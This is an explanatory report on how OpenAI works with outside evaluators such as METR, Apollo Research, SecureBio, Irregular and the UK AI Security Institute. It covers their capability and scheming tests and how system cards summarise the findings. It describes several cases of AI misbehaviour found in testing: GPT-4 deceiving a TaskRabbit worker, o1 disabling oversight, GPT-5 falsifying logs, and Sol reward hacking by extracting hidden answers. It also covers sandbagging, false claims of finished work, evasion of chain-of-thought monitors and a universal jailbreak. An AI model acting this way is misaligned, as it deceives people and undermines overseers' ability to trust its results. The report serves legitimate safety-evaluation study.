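# How OpenAI works with METR, Apollo Research and other outside evaluators

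## The evaluators, the Preparedness Framework and the first tests

OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities, and since GPT-4 in 2023 it has let outside organisations do some of that testing. These third-party evaluators run their own tests on a model or review the evidence OpenAI has gathered about its risks. OpenAI publishes much of what they find in the system card, a document released with a model that reports its safety tests and safeguards. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before a model's public release, so it can still change the decision to release it, while a later test mostly informs people about a model they are already using.

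### The Preparedness team and its Framework

OpenAI founded its Preparedness team in 2023 under Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist from MIT, to work out whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways of containing them. Its leadership has changed several times since. By August 2024 OpenAI had moved Madry off the team and placed the team under its Safety Systems group. In July 2026 the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company merged safety with research, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team. OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and AI self-improvement capabilities all report to Saachi Jain, the current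 head of safety. Both sides seem to agree that the work is now divided by subject among senior staff, but they dispute whether this arrangement still amounts to a team.

The policy has changed less than the staff. The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's procedure for tracking dangerous capabilities, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two thresholds. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open up new ones. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. At Critical, it also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, reviews the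 evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

In July 2026, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none as High in AI self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

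The earlier Framework, used in 2023 and 2024, had four risk levels, from low to critical, and four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. A model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category. Fortune (2025) described the 2025 update as a retreat from an earlier promise not to release anything above "medium" risk, and added that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical" model if a rival had already released something similar. Safeguards already counted under the old rule, however. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) says that a model that passed the high threshold could not be released until mitigations brought its score down to medium. The update instead requires safeguards that OpenAI judges sufficient. OpenAI also says it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk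 system without comparable safeguards, after confirming that the risk landscape has changed and saying so publicly.

The 2025 update also restricted thresholds to three Tracked Categories (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and removed persuasion from the Framework. OpenAI keeps a looser set of Research Categories, for which it is still working out threat models and tests. These include long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging, which is a model deliberately scoring below its ability in a test. Outside tests therefore do not all carry the same weight in a release decision. A measurement of virology skill bears directly on a High or Critical judgement, but there is no threshold for scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims its developer or user did not intend.

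### Why OpenAI asks outsiders, and for what

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) gives the company's reasons for using outside evaluators. The most persuasive is the risk of self-confirmation. A team that has built a test and interpreted its results will tend to find them convincing, and outsiders with other methods may notice what it missed. Specialist evaluators also bring skills that a software company may lack. Finally, OpenAI hopes that outside testing will make the public trust its safety claims more. That last reason depends on whether evaluators' contracts let them publish unwelcome findings.

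Its outside assessments take three forms:

- Independent evaluations, in which an outside team applies its own methods to a model and reaches its own conclusion about some capability.
- Methodology reviews, in which outsiders examine how OpenAI tested something and how it read the results. These suit experiments that need more computing infrastructure than an outside group is likely to have.
- Probing by subject-matter experts, who try realistic tasks from their own field on the model and fill in structured surveys on how much it helped.

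OpenAI distinguishes this work from red teaming, which it describes as stress-testing particular safeguards and producing data for building further tests. A red teamer tries to get a model to do something it should refuse, while a biologist probing a model for OpenAI estimates how much it would help a novice. For GPT-4o, the company recruited more than 100 external red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and worked on successive versions of the model from March to June 2024. OpenAI turned their findings into tests and, in some cases, training data. None of the red teamers had the task of judging whether GPT-4o was dangerous overall.

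### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, California, founded by Beth Barnes. It measures autonomy, meaning how well a model working as an agent with tools completes long tasks without human help. Apollo Research tests models for scheming and for the abilities they would need to scheme.

SecureBio works on biology and is known for its Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI cites alongside METR's work as an example of an independent evaluation. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests offensive cyber skills.

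The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, not an OpenAI contractor. OpenAI lists its work with the institute and its American counterpart separately from its third-party assessments. The two institutes have tested OpenAI models together. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a long technical report on their pre-deployment evaluation of o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model.

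### GPT-4 and ARC Evals, 2023

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and its first work for OpenAI examined whether GPT-4 could survive on its own. OpenAI explained in the system card accompanying its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had given ARC early access so that the team could assess "power-seeking", in particular whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources.

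ARC ran GPT-4 inside a simple looping program that let the model execute code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The team then asked whether such a program, running on a cloud service with a little money and an account for calling a language model, could earn more money, set up further copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down. ARC split this question into smaller tasks, including carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, making sensible high-level plans and hiding the traces the model had left on its current server.

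In one test that became famous, the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, and it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. The model succeeded at this one step, but ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at the task as a whole.

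That finding established less than it might seem to, and OpenAI was frank about why. ARC could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on the tasks in question, which might have improved its performance. The versions ARC tested were also somewhat less capable than the GPT-4 that OpenAI released. The released model had a longer context length (it could take in more text at once) and solved problems better, and OpenAI acknowledged that both improvements were relevant to the earlier versions' limitations. OpenAI wrote in the card that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning.

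OpenAI also classed the exercise as expert red teaming, alongside the work of more than 50 individual specialists. The category of third-party assessment did not exist yet. ARC's team developed the same idea further in its own research, calling it "autonomous replication and adaptation". The team was calling itself METR by December 2023, when it published that work in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023).

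### GPT-4o, August 2024

The GPT-4o card was the first with a separate section on outside evaluators' work, headed "Third party assessments". The section is short and follows OpenAI's own Preparedness evaluations. OpenAI presented the work of METR and Apollo Research as "an additional layer of validation" for risks from general autonomous capabilities.

METR ran a simple agent built on GPT-4o through a set of multi-step tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general research and computer use. It chose tasks that a model would need to be able to do before it posed either of two dangers, spreading copies of itself or speeding up AI research. For comparison, METR had people attempt tasks under various time limits. METR counts 77 tasks in 30 families, or groups of related tasks. OpenAI used the same numbers in August, but a later version of its system card has 86 tasks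 in 31 families.

The later version also includes the statement that METR did not find a significant increase in these capabilities over GPT-4. The August text lacked this statement, at least as readers quoted it at the time. In its own report, METR described GPT-4o as apparently more capable than GPT-4 Turbo and slightly less capable than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two statements can both be true if the improvement was small, but someone who read only the card would not learn that METR had seen any improvement.

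OpenAI's own tests had similar results. GPT-4o failed all 100 trials of the company's autonomous replication tasks, though it completed some substeps. It also failed all ten trials on a selection of machine learning tasks from METR.

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-4o had the abilities needed for scheming. It defined scheming as an AI gaming its oversight mechanisms as a means to a goal, for instance by gaming evaluations or undermining security measures. To do this, a model would have to understand its own situation and what its overseers believe. Apollo tested both with 14 tasks, some of which were question-answering and others of which required the model to act as an agent.

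| Ability | Test | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of itself | The SAD benchmark, a set of questions on a model's awareness of its own situation | Moderate |
| Theory of mind, in answers | A question set from the UK AI Security Institute on what characters in short texts believe | Strong |
| Reasoning about itself, in action | Five tasks the model can solve only by noticing that it must modify itself or a future copy | Weak |
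| Theory of mind, in action | Four tasks that depend on using, sustaining or creating false beliefs in others | Weak |
| Both together | 33 scenarios in which the model must see that its aims differ from its developers' and comply only under oversight | Weak |

"Strong" meant passing at least half the tasks at the hard level, "moderate" meant passing at medium difficulty, and "weak" meant passing only at the easy level. The results suggest that GPT-4o could answer questions about beliefs and about itself, but made little use of that knowledge when it had to act. Apollo concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

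That inference has a weakness, because Apollo used basic agents and made only a modest effort to draw out the model's best performance. A low score under those conditions shows only the minimum the model can do. This probably didn't matter much for GPT-4o, which did badly as an agent in everyone's tests, but the same inference would be much less reliable for a more capable model.

The timing is harder to excuse, because METR and Apollo did their work after OpenAI had released the text version of GPT-4o, so nothing they found could have delayed that release. OpenAI also didn't cite their findings as a basis for the model's official rating. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the company's own evaluations and rated GPT-4o medium overall because of a borderline result in persuasion. OpenAI later wrote that, starting with GPT-4, it had supported independent evaluations on early checkpoints (saved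 versions of a model from some point in its training) before deployment. That describes the ARC test well enough, but not METR and Apollo's work on GPT-4o.

In *GPT-4o System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Stein-Perlman (2024) welcomed the system card's publication and called the outside assessments better than nothing, but said pre-deployment evaluation would be much better. Stein-Perlman also wanted OpenAI to share some of its cybersecurity tasks, and thought the ratings meant little because the Framework's "high" thresholds were so high and its "medium" ones so inconsequential.

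A commenter under the post objected that the card did not mention fine-tuning the model for the tests. This was mistaken about OpenAI's own evaluations, since the company wrote that it had used custom training where relevant and had built a research version of GPT-4o that answered dangerous biology questions without refusing. The objection was stronger for the outside assessments, and OpenAI had pointed out the same gap a year earlier in its account of the ARC test. The commenter was still confident that GPT-4o could not scheme, and later withdrew the suggestion that fine-tuning matters especially for scheming tests.

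METR kept testing OpenAI's models, and its access grew. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, METR (2026) had the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers and which users normally see at most in summary. METR lists the following reports on OpenAI models since 2024 as partnerships with the company:

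- GPT-4o: 7 August 2024
- o1-preview, in a report that also covers o1-mini: 12 September 2024
- o1, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 31 January 2025
- GPT-4.5: 27 February 2025
- o3 and o4-mini: 16 April 2025
- GPT-5: 7 August 2025
- GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 19 November 2025
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 26 June 2026

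## METR's and Apollo Research's tests and how system cards reported them

METR's main measure of how well a model works on its own is the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a model with a two-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model can run. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

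### How METR calculates a time horizon

In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates as it measures new models, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. METR assembles over a hundred self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the task's human time. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.
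3. It connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. After adjusting the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, METR runs the agent six times on each task in the main set.
4. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs that look like reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or scorer. Several human reviewers then decide which runs to re-score.
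5. METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the predicted success rate is one half. Because the curve uses logarithms, going from one hour to two is the same step as going from ten to twenty.

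METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% time horizon of about 30 minutes. A logistic curve through those two points has a slope (β) of about 0.57, which implies a success rate of roughly 16% on 20-hour tasks. METR also tested the model and an early checkpoint on two software projects that it thought would take a programmer more than 20 hours, and all ten attempts failed.

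The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people with little background on the project, whom METR compares to a new hire or freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would probably be faster.

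Time horizons measured on software tasks also don't generalize well to other kinds of work. METR (2026) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, the error bars have usually spanned a factor of about two in each direction, and they have widened as models have begun to succeed at most of the tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

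### How cheating changes the result

METR normally counts a reward hack as a failure. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible reward hacks, and reviewers confirmed 14 as real. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the estimate by about an hour. The effect was larger for GPT-5.4, which METR added to its page in April 2026. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites GPT-5.4 as an example of why human review matters, because review cut the estimate from the 13 or so hours implied by the model's apparent successes to about 6.

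In June 2026, METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on the choice of rule. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same simple agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Model | 50% time horizon, cheating counted as failure | 50% time horizon, cheating counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | about 3 hours 48 minutes |
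| GPT-5.4 | about 6 hours | about 13 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 11.3 hours | over 270 hours |

The 95% confidence interval for Sol's 11.3-hour estimate runs from 5 to 40 hours. METR also tried dropping the cheating runs, which gave an estimate of 71 hours and an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Dropping those runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The suite has so few long tasks that a handful of runs can move the 50% point a long way.

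None of the three rules is obviously right. If METR counts a run with a shortcut as a success, the model gets credit for work it didn't do. If METR counts it as a failure, the model gets no credit for a task it might have completed without the shortcut, so the 11.3-hour figure could well be too low. METR didn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement.

METR still judged that Sol did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Together these suggested that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research, and so could not fully automate AI research and development. This inference seems reasonable, partly because OpenAI had not rated the model even High in this category. But METR's own measurement contributed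 little to it, and a trend is weak evidence against a sudden break from that trend.

The cheating rate depends partly on the test. METR thinks the prompts in the scaffold and the wording of the tasks can affect it. In its own cyber tests, the UK AI Security Institute found slightly less attempted cheating in Sol than in GPT-5.5.

### What OpenAI gave METR in each round

METR tested an earlier checkpoint of o1 than the one OpenAI released. The next round of testing to draw attention, in April 2025, covered o3 and o4-mini. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had little time to test the models, used only simple scaffolds, and expected that more effort would produce higher scores. METR also said that capability testing before release was not enough by itself to manage risk. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

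METR had three weeks to test GPT-5, released in August 2025, and could read the model's chain of thought in some tests. A monitor built on o4-mini searched 789 runs for signs of sandbagging and found no clear evidence of it. METR's staff also read some of the reasoning and found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested and changed its approach accordingly. In one run it correctly named METR and the task.

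METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the other new element an "assurance checklist". METR asked OpenAI about things it couldn't test itself, including whether OpenAI had suppressed any relevant capabilities, whether it had trained the model in a way that would push it to hide misaligned reasoning, and whether its researchers knew of results that contradicted METR's. These answers matter because a low score can have an innocent or a worrying explanation, and the score alone doesn't show which.

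With this information, METR could draw conclusions about danger as well as about test scores. As summarised in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR considered three threats:

- The model speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold.
- The model strategically misleads researchers about its abilities, or sabotages further AI development.
- The model replicates itself and operates outside human control, which METR calls rogue replication.

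METR thought all three threats were unlikely with GPT-5, and with further advances up to about as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. GPT-5's time horizon, which METR now gives as 2 hours 17 minutes, was in line with the trend and seemed far short of what these threats would require.

The round for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was shorter and less orderly. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November, which OpenAI confirmed as final on 11 November. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR collected its main results after that warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. METR read the reasoning in only 81 transcripts and wrote that its evidence against sandbagging was weak.

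This time METR also extrapolated the growth in OpenAI's time horizons, making a deliberately high forecast of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It argued that even 20 hours would fall short of what a tenfold research speed-up or rogue replication would require, since agents tend to do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. GPT-5.4's reviewed figure of about 6 hours was well below the forecast, though its unreviewed figure of about 13 hours would have nearly reached it.

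For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI added a setup guide for its coding agent Codex, updated answers to a risk questionnaire and information about misbehaviour during internal use. METR's access clearly improved between April 2025 and June 2026, but its time-horizon test became less informative over the same period, so its conclusions depended more on what OpenAI told it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that it had assumed OpenAI's assurances were true without independently verifying them.

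### Apollo's tests for scheming and sandbagging

Apollo puts a model in a simulated job, gives it tools and some reason to act covertly, and watches whether it does. It had tested GPT-4o only for the abilities that scheming requires. By December 2024 it was testing whether models would actually scheme, and it found that o1 tried to disable an oversight mechanism in about 5% of runs when it had a strong goal and expected a shutdown.

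For GPT-5, Apollo ran 26 evaluations with more than 4,600 samples. OpenAI reported that the model took deceptive actions in roughly 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3. A helpful-only version of GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to answer every request, did so in 28%. These tests are designed to elicit deception, so the rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. But the gap between the two versions of GPT-5 suggests that safety training suppresses a tendency the model would otherwise show often.

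One of the tests pressured GPT-5 to falsify a log, for example to keep an aircraft in service. By default the model was honest. It took the covert action 3.4% of the time when Apollo gave it a weak goal, and 20.7% of the time when the prompt described the goal as its only measure of success. The model often cited that wording as its justification. This is deception, though arguably closer to following a bad instruction too literally than to pursuing a hidden aim. A careless user could write such a prompt without meaning to cause deception.

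Apollo had limited access to GPT-5's reasoning, which let it look for evaluation awareness, where a model recognises, or appears to recognise, that it is being tested. The model often reasoned about what a grader would want. It did so less often in runs where it acted covertly, which is some evidence that it behaves better when it suspects a test. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was similar overall, though OpenAI reported that Apollo found more sandbagging and more false claims of having finished work on particular tasks. Apollo thought that model was probably not capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming.

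Apollo's sandbagging test gives a model a reason to answer badly on purpose. For GPT-5.5, the reason was that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove knowledge from the model or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on both question-and-answer versions and 99.6% on a related task. However, in 52% of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% of the control samples. The high scores could therefore mean that the model has no tendency to sandbag, or that it answered correctly because it recognized the test. Apollo found evidence for the second explanation only because it could read the model's reasoning.

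### OpenAI's recommendations, and its own summaries

OpenAI published its playbook on 29 May 2026, after several rounds of this kind. It mainly recommends that evaluators state what claim a test supports and choose the test setup accordingly. To measure the most a model can do, they should use the strongest realistic scaffold, tools and budget. To compare models, they should keep the setup fixed, as METR does. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest credible attack. If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, they should report the result as a lower bound.

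OpenAI also lists five things that can distort a score:

- reward hacking
- refusals
- contamination, where the model has already seen the answers or can look them up
- broken tasks
- sandbagging

The playbook says evaluators should check for these every time and show readers how much the result depends on their decisions. These are sensible standards for capability tests, but OpenAI says the playbook doesn't try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, so much of Apollo's work falls outside it.

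OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, so that they test its models with the tool that many users have. METR had tried this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and got a time horizon of under an hour, far below the result from its own scaffold. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different way of working. Codex can serve as a baseline, but it would have been a poor choice as the only setup for METR's tasks.

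OpenAI's system cards don't always meet the playbook's standard for reporting. The GPT-5 card summarizes METR's work at length, including the confidence interval, the main assurances and METR's criticism that the best moment to act would have passed before it got access if the model had posed one of the three risks. METR's progress report lists "many cases" of cheating among the main results of reading GPT-5's reasoning, but in the card OpenAI mentioned only that METR's full report had examples.

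In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card, OpenAI included METR's time horizon, the interval around it, the six-month forecast and the conclusion that METR's robustness checks found no serious problem. It left out the bug warning, the number of reward hacks and METR's doubts about its evidence on sandbagging. OpenAI also wrote that it had confirmed METR was "not missing key information", but didn't say that METR hadn't verified this.

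In its one-paragraph summary for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported the unusually high cheating rate, METR's refusal to treat the time horizon as robust, and METR's judgement about automated AI research. It left out METR's three time horizon estimates, which ranged from 11 hours to over 270. Six weeks earlier, the playbook had asked evaluators to show how far a result depends on disqualified runs, and these estimates show that. OpenAI also added its own explanation, that the cheating may reflect better instruction following and training for persistence. That may be correct, but METR's report doesn't make this argument, and a reader of the card would find it easier to accept without knowing how widely the estimates varied.

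The system cards reported METR's conclusions fairly well but tended to omit METR's reasons for doubting them. This does not amount to concealment, since OpenAI directs readers to METR's full reports.

### What METR's warning means for GPT-6 Astra

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, and that OpenAI had caught some of this behaviour in internal use and told METR about it. METR thought this meant OpenAI would probably also notice something worse. It warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because the model might have learned in training to avoid detection.

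OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of internal coding work. OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought was less useful for monitoring. In tests that pushed the model to evade monitors, it could sandbag undetected, though OpenAI had instructed it to evade them in most of these cases. The improvement in ordinary behaviour may well be real, but METR and Apollo had both relied on chains of thought to decide whether to trust a good result, and that check is weaker for Astra.

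As of 20 November 2026, METR's list of evaluations had no report on GPT-6 Astra or its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. METR had written in its Sol report that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation could not determine whether models were merely getting better at evading monitors. METR believes that answering this question requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

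## Outside tests of biological and cyber capabilities

In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as High in biological and chemical risk and Critical in cybersecurity, its first Critical rating in that category. Outsiders contributed some of the evidence for both ratings.

Outside evaluators did less of the testing than readers may assume. The Astra system card lists SecureBio both as the source of a question set that OpenAI ran itself and as an evaluator that ran its own tests. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight release, outside assessors reviewed OpenAI's methods but ran no tests of their own.

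### Question sets that OpenAI runs itself

A model has High biological capability if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI thinks laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, especially the knowledge people pick up by doing experiments and rarely write down. It therefore uses four tests of how well a model troubleshoots experiments, and outsiders supplied or helped to write the questions for three of them.

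| Test | Source of the questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | SecureBio | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published lab protocols | FutureHouse, adapted by OpenAI | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | Gryphon Scientific and OpenAI | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | OpenAI, with scientists it recruited | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

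SecureBio's set has 322 questions. Each describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%. The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded up to 31% for its threshold. Astra scores far above that with or without an adjustment for refusals.

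Adjusting for refusals matters much more for the 60 questions that OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, which lowers the score even if the model could have answered correctly. OpenAI therefore also reports a second score that counts every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as a success. Astra scored 63.33% (38 questions) before this adjustment and 90% (54 questions) after it, which implies that 16 of its responses were refusals or deliberately incomplete. Astra would have reached the threshold of 48 by answering ten of those 16 questions correctly.

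Astra probably could have answered the questions it refused, since it got 38 of the other 44 right (86%). But the refused questions are not a random sample and may be harder than the rest. The lower score counts every refusal as wrong and the higher one counts every refusal as correct, so the two are best read as bounds. A helpful-only model would give a clearer answer, and OpenAI used such a model in three of its four tests for Critical biological capability. All four tests use laboratory data from outside companies and academics, and Astra stayed below the threshold on each.

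OpenAI counted three of the four High tests as above threshold; without the adjustment, it would have counted two. Astra might well have kept its High rating anyway, because OpenAI applies that rating as a precaution, but the raw scores alone would give readers a different impression of the evidence. OpenAI also thinks two of the tests, including the one it built with Gryphon Scientific, may have become too easy to be informative, and it is considering retiring them.

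### SecureBio's own tests and the expert panels

SecureBio had access to a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards for its own assessment of Astra. It ran the capability tests with OpenAI's safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous content) switched off. The pre-release checkpoint scored 57.8% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. SecureBio excludes refused questions from its scoring, so this figure isn't directly comparable with either of OpenAI's.

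Astra's other results were more mixed. It scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and worse on the WCB benchmark (61.6% against 67.6%). It improved more on tasks that required it to work as an agent. When SecureBio asked the helpful-only version to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, it reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. The helpful-only versions of the two models scored almost the same on a test of evading biosecurity screening. One of Astra's responses was the first to get full marks on that test, though SecureBio's experts were unsure that it would work in practice.

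SecureBio also tested whether the safeguards stopped harmful requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. The answers Astra gave to the other harmful requests, about one in six, may not all be dangerous. When SecureBio tested Sol, it noted that such answers vary a lot in how much risk they carry.

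None of these scores directly measures how much a model would help a particular person through a whole project. OpenAI tried to assess this for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 by giving a panel of biologists a helpful-only model and asking them to work through their own scenarios from beginning to end. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. They also noted where it gave real help with a step and where it only summarised. OpenAI used the results in its deployment assessments and reported them in both system cards.

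The panels tested more realistic work than a multiple-choice exam does, but the experts had to imagine what a novice could do. A novice may lose weeks to a wrong instruction that an expert can spot and ignore. Watching novices in a laboratory would provide better evidence, and OpenAI says that further studies of this kind could still change its conclusion that Astra should count as High.

### Cyber tests by Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute

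Irregular tested Astra on three sets of challenges. The most demanding, FrontierCyber, uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws, so the model often has to find a previously unknown vulnerability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
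| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (long, multi-stage attacks), average success | 27% | 59% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so Irregular's labels, which reflect predicted difficulty, are an imperfect guide to how hard the challenges are for these models. Astra's successful runs cost about a third as much as Sol's, assuming equal prices per token. The lower cost matters because an attacker can make repeated attempts.

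Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's summary includes that limit. It also lists browsers among the targets in which Astra found new vulnerabilities, but does not mention that Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox, a protection that a real attacker would also have to break.

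OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to hardened systems, so Irregular's results alone would not clearly have justified the rating. OpenAI's own tests produced stronger and more alarming evidence, although people usually worry that a developer will underrate its own model. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra without guiding it, and the model developed working exploits against both a widely used browser and a hardened operating system. Astra had web access and up to 64 helper agents in these tests, whereas Irregular reported working without public internet access, which may explain some of the difference.

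The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5 in April. AISI uses 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, and GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level ones on average, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. However, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that the network had no active defences.

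These results also depend on how much computing power AISI allows. In its playbook, OpenAI cites an AISI test in which increasing the computing budget tenfold improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget.

AISI's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards was more troubling. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. It worked on all the malicious cyber queries that OpenAI had provided. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI was unable to verify the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That seems slightly too strong if other outsiders did test the final version,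 but their results also reached the public through OpenAI, and AISI never got a proper attempt at breaking the new safeguards. OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming organisations looked for jailbreaks in Astra and found none that met its criteria for severity.

### The review of gpt-oss

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and OpenAI can't take it back. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore fine-tuned it adversarially to test whether a malicious actor could raise it to High capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity.

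OpenAI asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it, because few of them could have repeated it at full strength and a weaker attempt would have revealed little about the worst case. Over several weeks, OpenAI gave the reviewers records of its test runs and details of the fine-tuning. The reviewers recommended improvements to the fine-tuning method and the evaluations.

The reviewers' feedback led OpenAI to change the final fine-tuning process. In the gpt-oss paper and system card, OpenAI listed the recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had declined the others. In its November 2025 account, OpenAI said that the reviewers had found gaps relevant to the decision and that it had addressed them, but it did not name the gaps.

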